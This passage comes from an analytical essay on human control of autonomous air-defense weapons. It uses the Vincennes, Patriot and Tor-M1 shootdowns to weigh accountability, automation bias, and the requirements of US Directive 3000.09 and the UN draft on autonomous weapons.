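Flight 655 counts against the view that human involvement is a safeguard in itself, because Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The Patriot shootdowns are equally strong evidence against leaving the decision to the machine.

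A rule for ships like the Vincennes could instead require the system to highlight data that contradict an aircraft's hostile label. The captain would still decide whether to fire, but a false report that the aircraft was descending would be harder to accept.

These lessons may not fully apply to newer weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace why an input led to a result, while machine-learning systems derive their rules from training data and may fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. An operator who struggled to understand Patriot would probably find a machine-learning system harder to question.

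The F/A-18 case suggests that decisions made by fixed rules are harder to trace in practice than in theory. Published accounts still disagree on whether Patriot mislabeled a real jet or displayed a false track caused by interference. Even engineers who know exactly how the software handles an input may be unable to reconstruct the signals it received in combat.

### Accountability and moral judgment

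Others defend human approval while accepting that it may prevent few errors. They argue that a person should judge whether an attack is justified and bear responsibility for the decision to use lethal force. The 2025 draft states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines." A named person who approved the shot can explain it, and a court can punish them if they acted unlawfully.

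The record of punishment gives this argument only limited support:

| Shootdown | What a person did | Consequence for those involved |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | The captain authorized the shot | The United States punished nobody |
| Tornado | An operator probably approved the shot | US Central Command found no negligence |
| F/A-18 | The director ordered launchers to ready | An Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command said no discipline was warranted |
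| Flight 752 | The operator fired without a superior's approval | An Iranian court convicted ten people and sentenced the Tor-M1's commander to 13 years |

Only Iran imposed criminal punishment, and its operator was the only one who had fired without the required permission. Investigators of the Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns accepted that the people who fired had acted reasonably or within their rules, given what they knew. A person had approved the shot in both cases, but this did not lead to punishment. An Army board wanted to reprimand one American, the tactical director, who by Hawley's account had not meant to approve a shot.

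The Iranian case best supports the accountability argument, because the approval rule gave the authorities a clear standard for judging the crew. But Iran's government also had reason to emphasize the operator's disobedience, since senior officials had kept the airport open and put missile units near its flight paths. A rule that makes one person answerable can also draw attention away from his superiors' decisions.

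Accountability can also mean establishing publicly what happened. In 1988 the cruiser's data tapes were better evidence of this than the witnesses' memories. Requiring such records to be kept and disclosed might therefore do as much for accountability as requiring human approval. The 2025 draft covers part of this by requiring states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate humanitarian law.

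The argument from moral judgment has a different difficulty, because operators cannot weigh lives they do not know are at stake. The Patriot crews and the Tor-M1 operator thought they were firing at missiles. Only the Vincennes crew, who thought their target was an F-14, believed the shot would kill people. In air defense, then, moral judgment depends on correct identification. It may matter more for weapons whose operators can see people in the target area.

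### Approval alone or approval with conditions

On one view, a system is under adequate human control if an authorized person approves each shot. In 2014, answering a question to the UK Ministry of Defence, Lord Astor of Hever named Phalanx as one of the few British systems that find their own targets, but added that a human still had to authorize the release of its weapons. A rule requiring such approval is easy to write and to check afterward, and following it takes less time than searching for more evidence.

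Bode and Watts agree with critics who say that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target is not real control. They want international law to require that operators understand the system and the situation and be able to question the machine's output. They also want limits on the weapon's design and on where it operates, but they consider human control at the moment of use more important.

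Other proposals add measurable conditions, such as the five-second window that Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends. That window would have changed little in these cases, because the people who fired at the Tornado and the two airliners had far longer than five seconds. The F/A-18 engagement was the fastest, but the proposal's exclusion for time-critical defense would probably have exempted it.

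### What the American directive and the UN draft require

The 25 January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator. The directive's central requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

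The directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so a military program must meet its testing and training requirements even if an operator approves each target. But it exempts some systems from an additional review by senior officials, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks. Much of what Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do fits that description.

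The UN draft of December 2025 uses a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control." It is more specific about how to provide that control, but most of its measures are things states "should" do.

| Condition | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every shot | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Minimum time to decide | None | None |
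| Information for the operator | Controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand | Understandable controls and displays, and effects that users can anticipate |
| Training | Covers what the system can and cannot do | Covers the same, with separate measures against automation bias |
| Area and duration | Engagements must stay within the time and area the commander intends | Limits on area, duration, target types and number of engagements |

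Both texts rely on judgment being "appropriate," a word that leaves militaries wide discretion, and neither requires a person to approve every shot. The UN draft comes closer to what Bode and Watts want because it covers operators' understanding of the system and their tendency to trust it too much, but it does not require that operators have enough time or an independent source of information.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria told the later preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. In den Bosch said the final version still contained a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability.

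The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure.

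### Whether the rules would have changed the outcomes

Of the four aircraft, White's F/A-18 was the most likely to have benefited from either text. Clearer displays and better training on the system's modes might have kept the tactical director's order from causing a launch. The draft's other controls would have helped less. The draft includes a way to deactivate the weapon, but the launchers were on standby until the director gave the order. A limit on the number of engagements would not have stopped the first shot.

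Either text might also have helped prevent the Tornado shootdown, if the Army had applied it strictly. Realistic testing could have exposed the overly broad missile criteria, and limits on target types could have led the Army to narrow them to Iraqi weapons. But a commander could have satisfied the draft by limiting Patriot to "anti-radiation missiles," which is how the software misclassified the Tornado. Written requirements also do not guarantee better training. Patriot's training shortfalls persisted for years after the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012.

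The rules might have improved the displays on the Vincennes, since the large screens did not show altitude. However, Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and reviewers before the accident might have considered its displays understandable. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have saved Flight 655. Neither text would have clearly prohibited the standing order to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

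Additional limits on targets would not have prevented these mistakes, because such limits offer little protection when the target is misidentified. In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. Missiles and fighter jets are military by nature, and in all four cases the crew or the software misidentified the target as one of these.

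The directive does not apply to Flight 752 because it binds only American forces. The UN draft's limits on where a weapon operates would have been a reason not to put a Tor-M1 near the flight paths of an open airport. But the draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and the Tor-M1's operator had identified the target and decided to fire. The operator broke Iran's own rule on approval, which was already stricter than either text.
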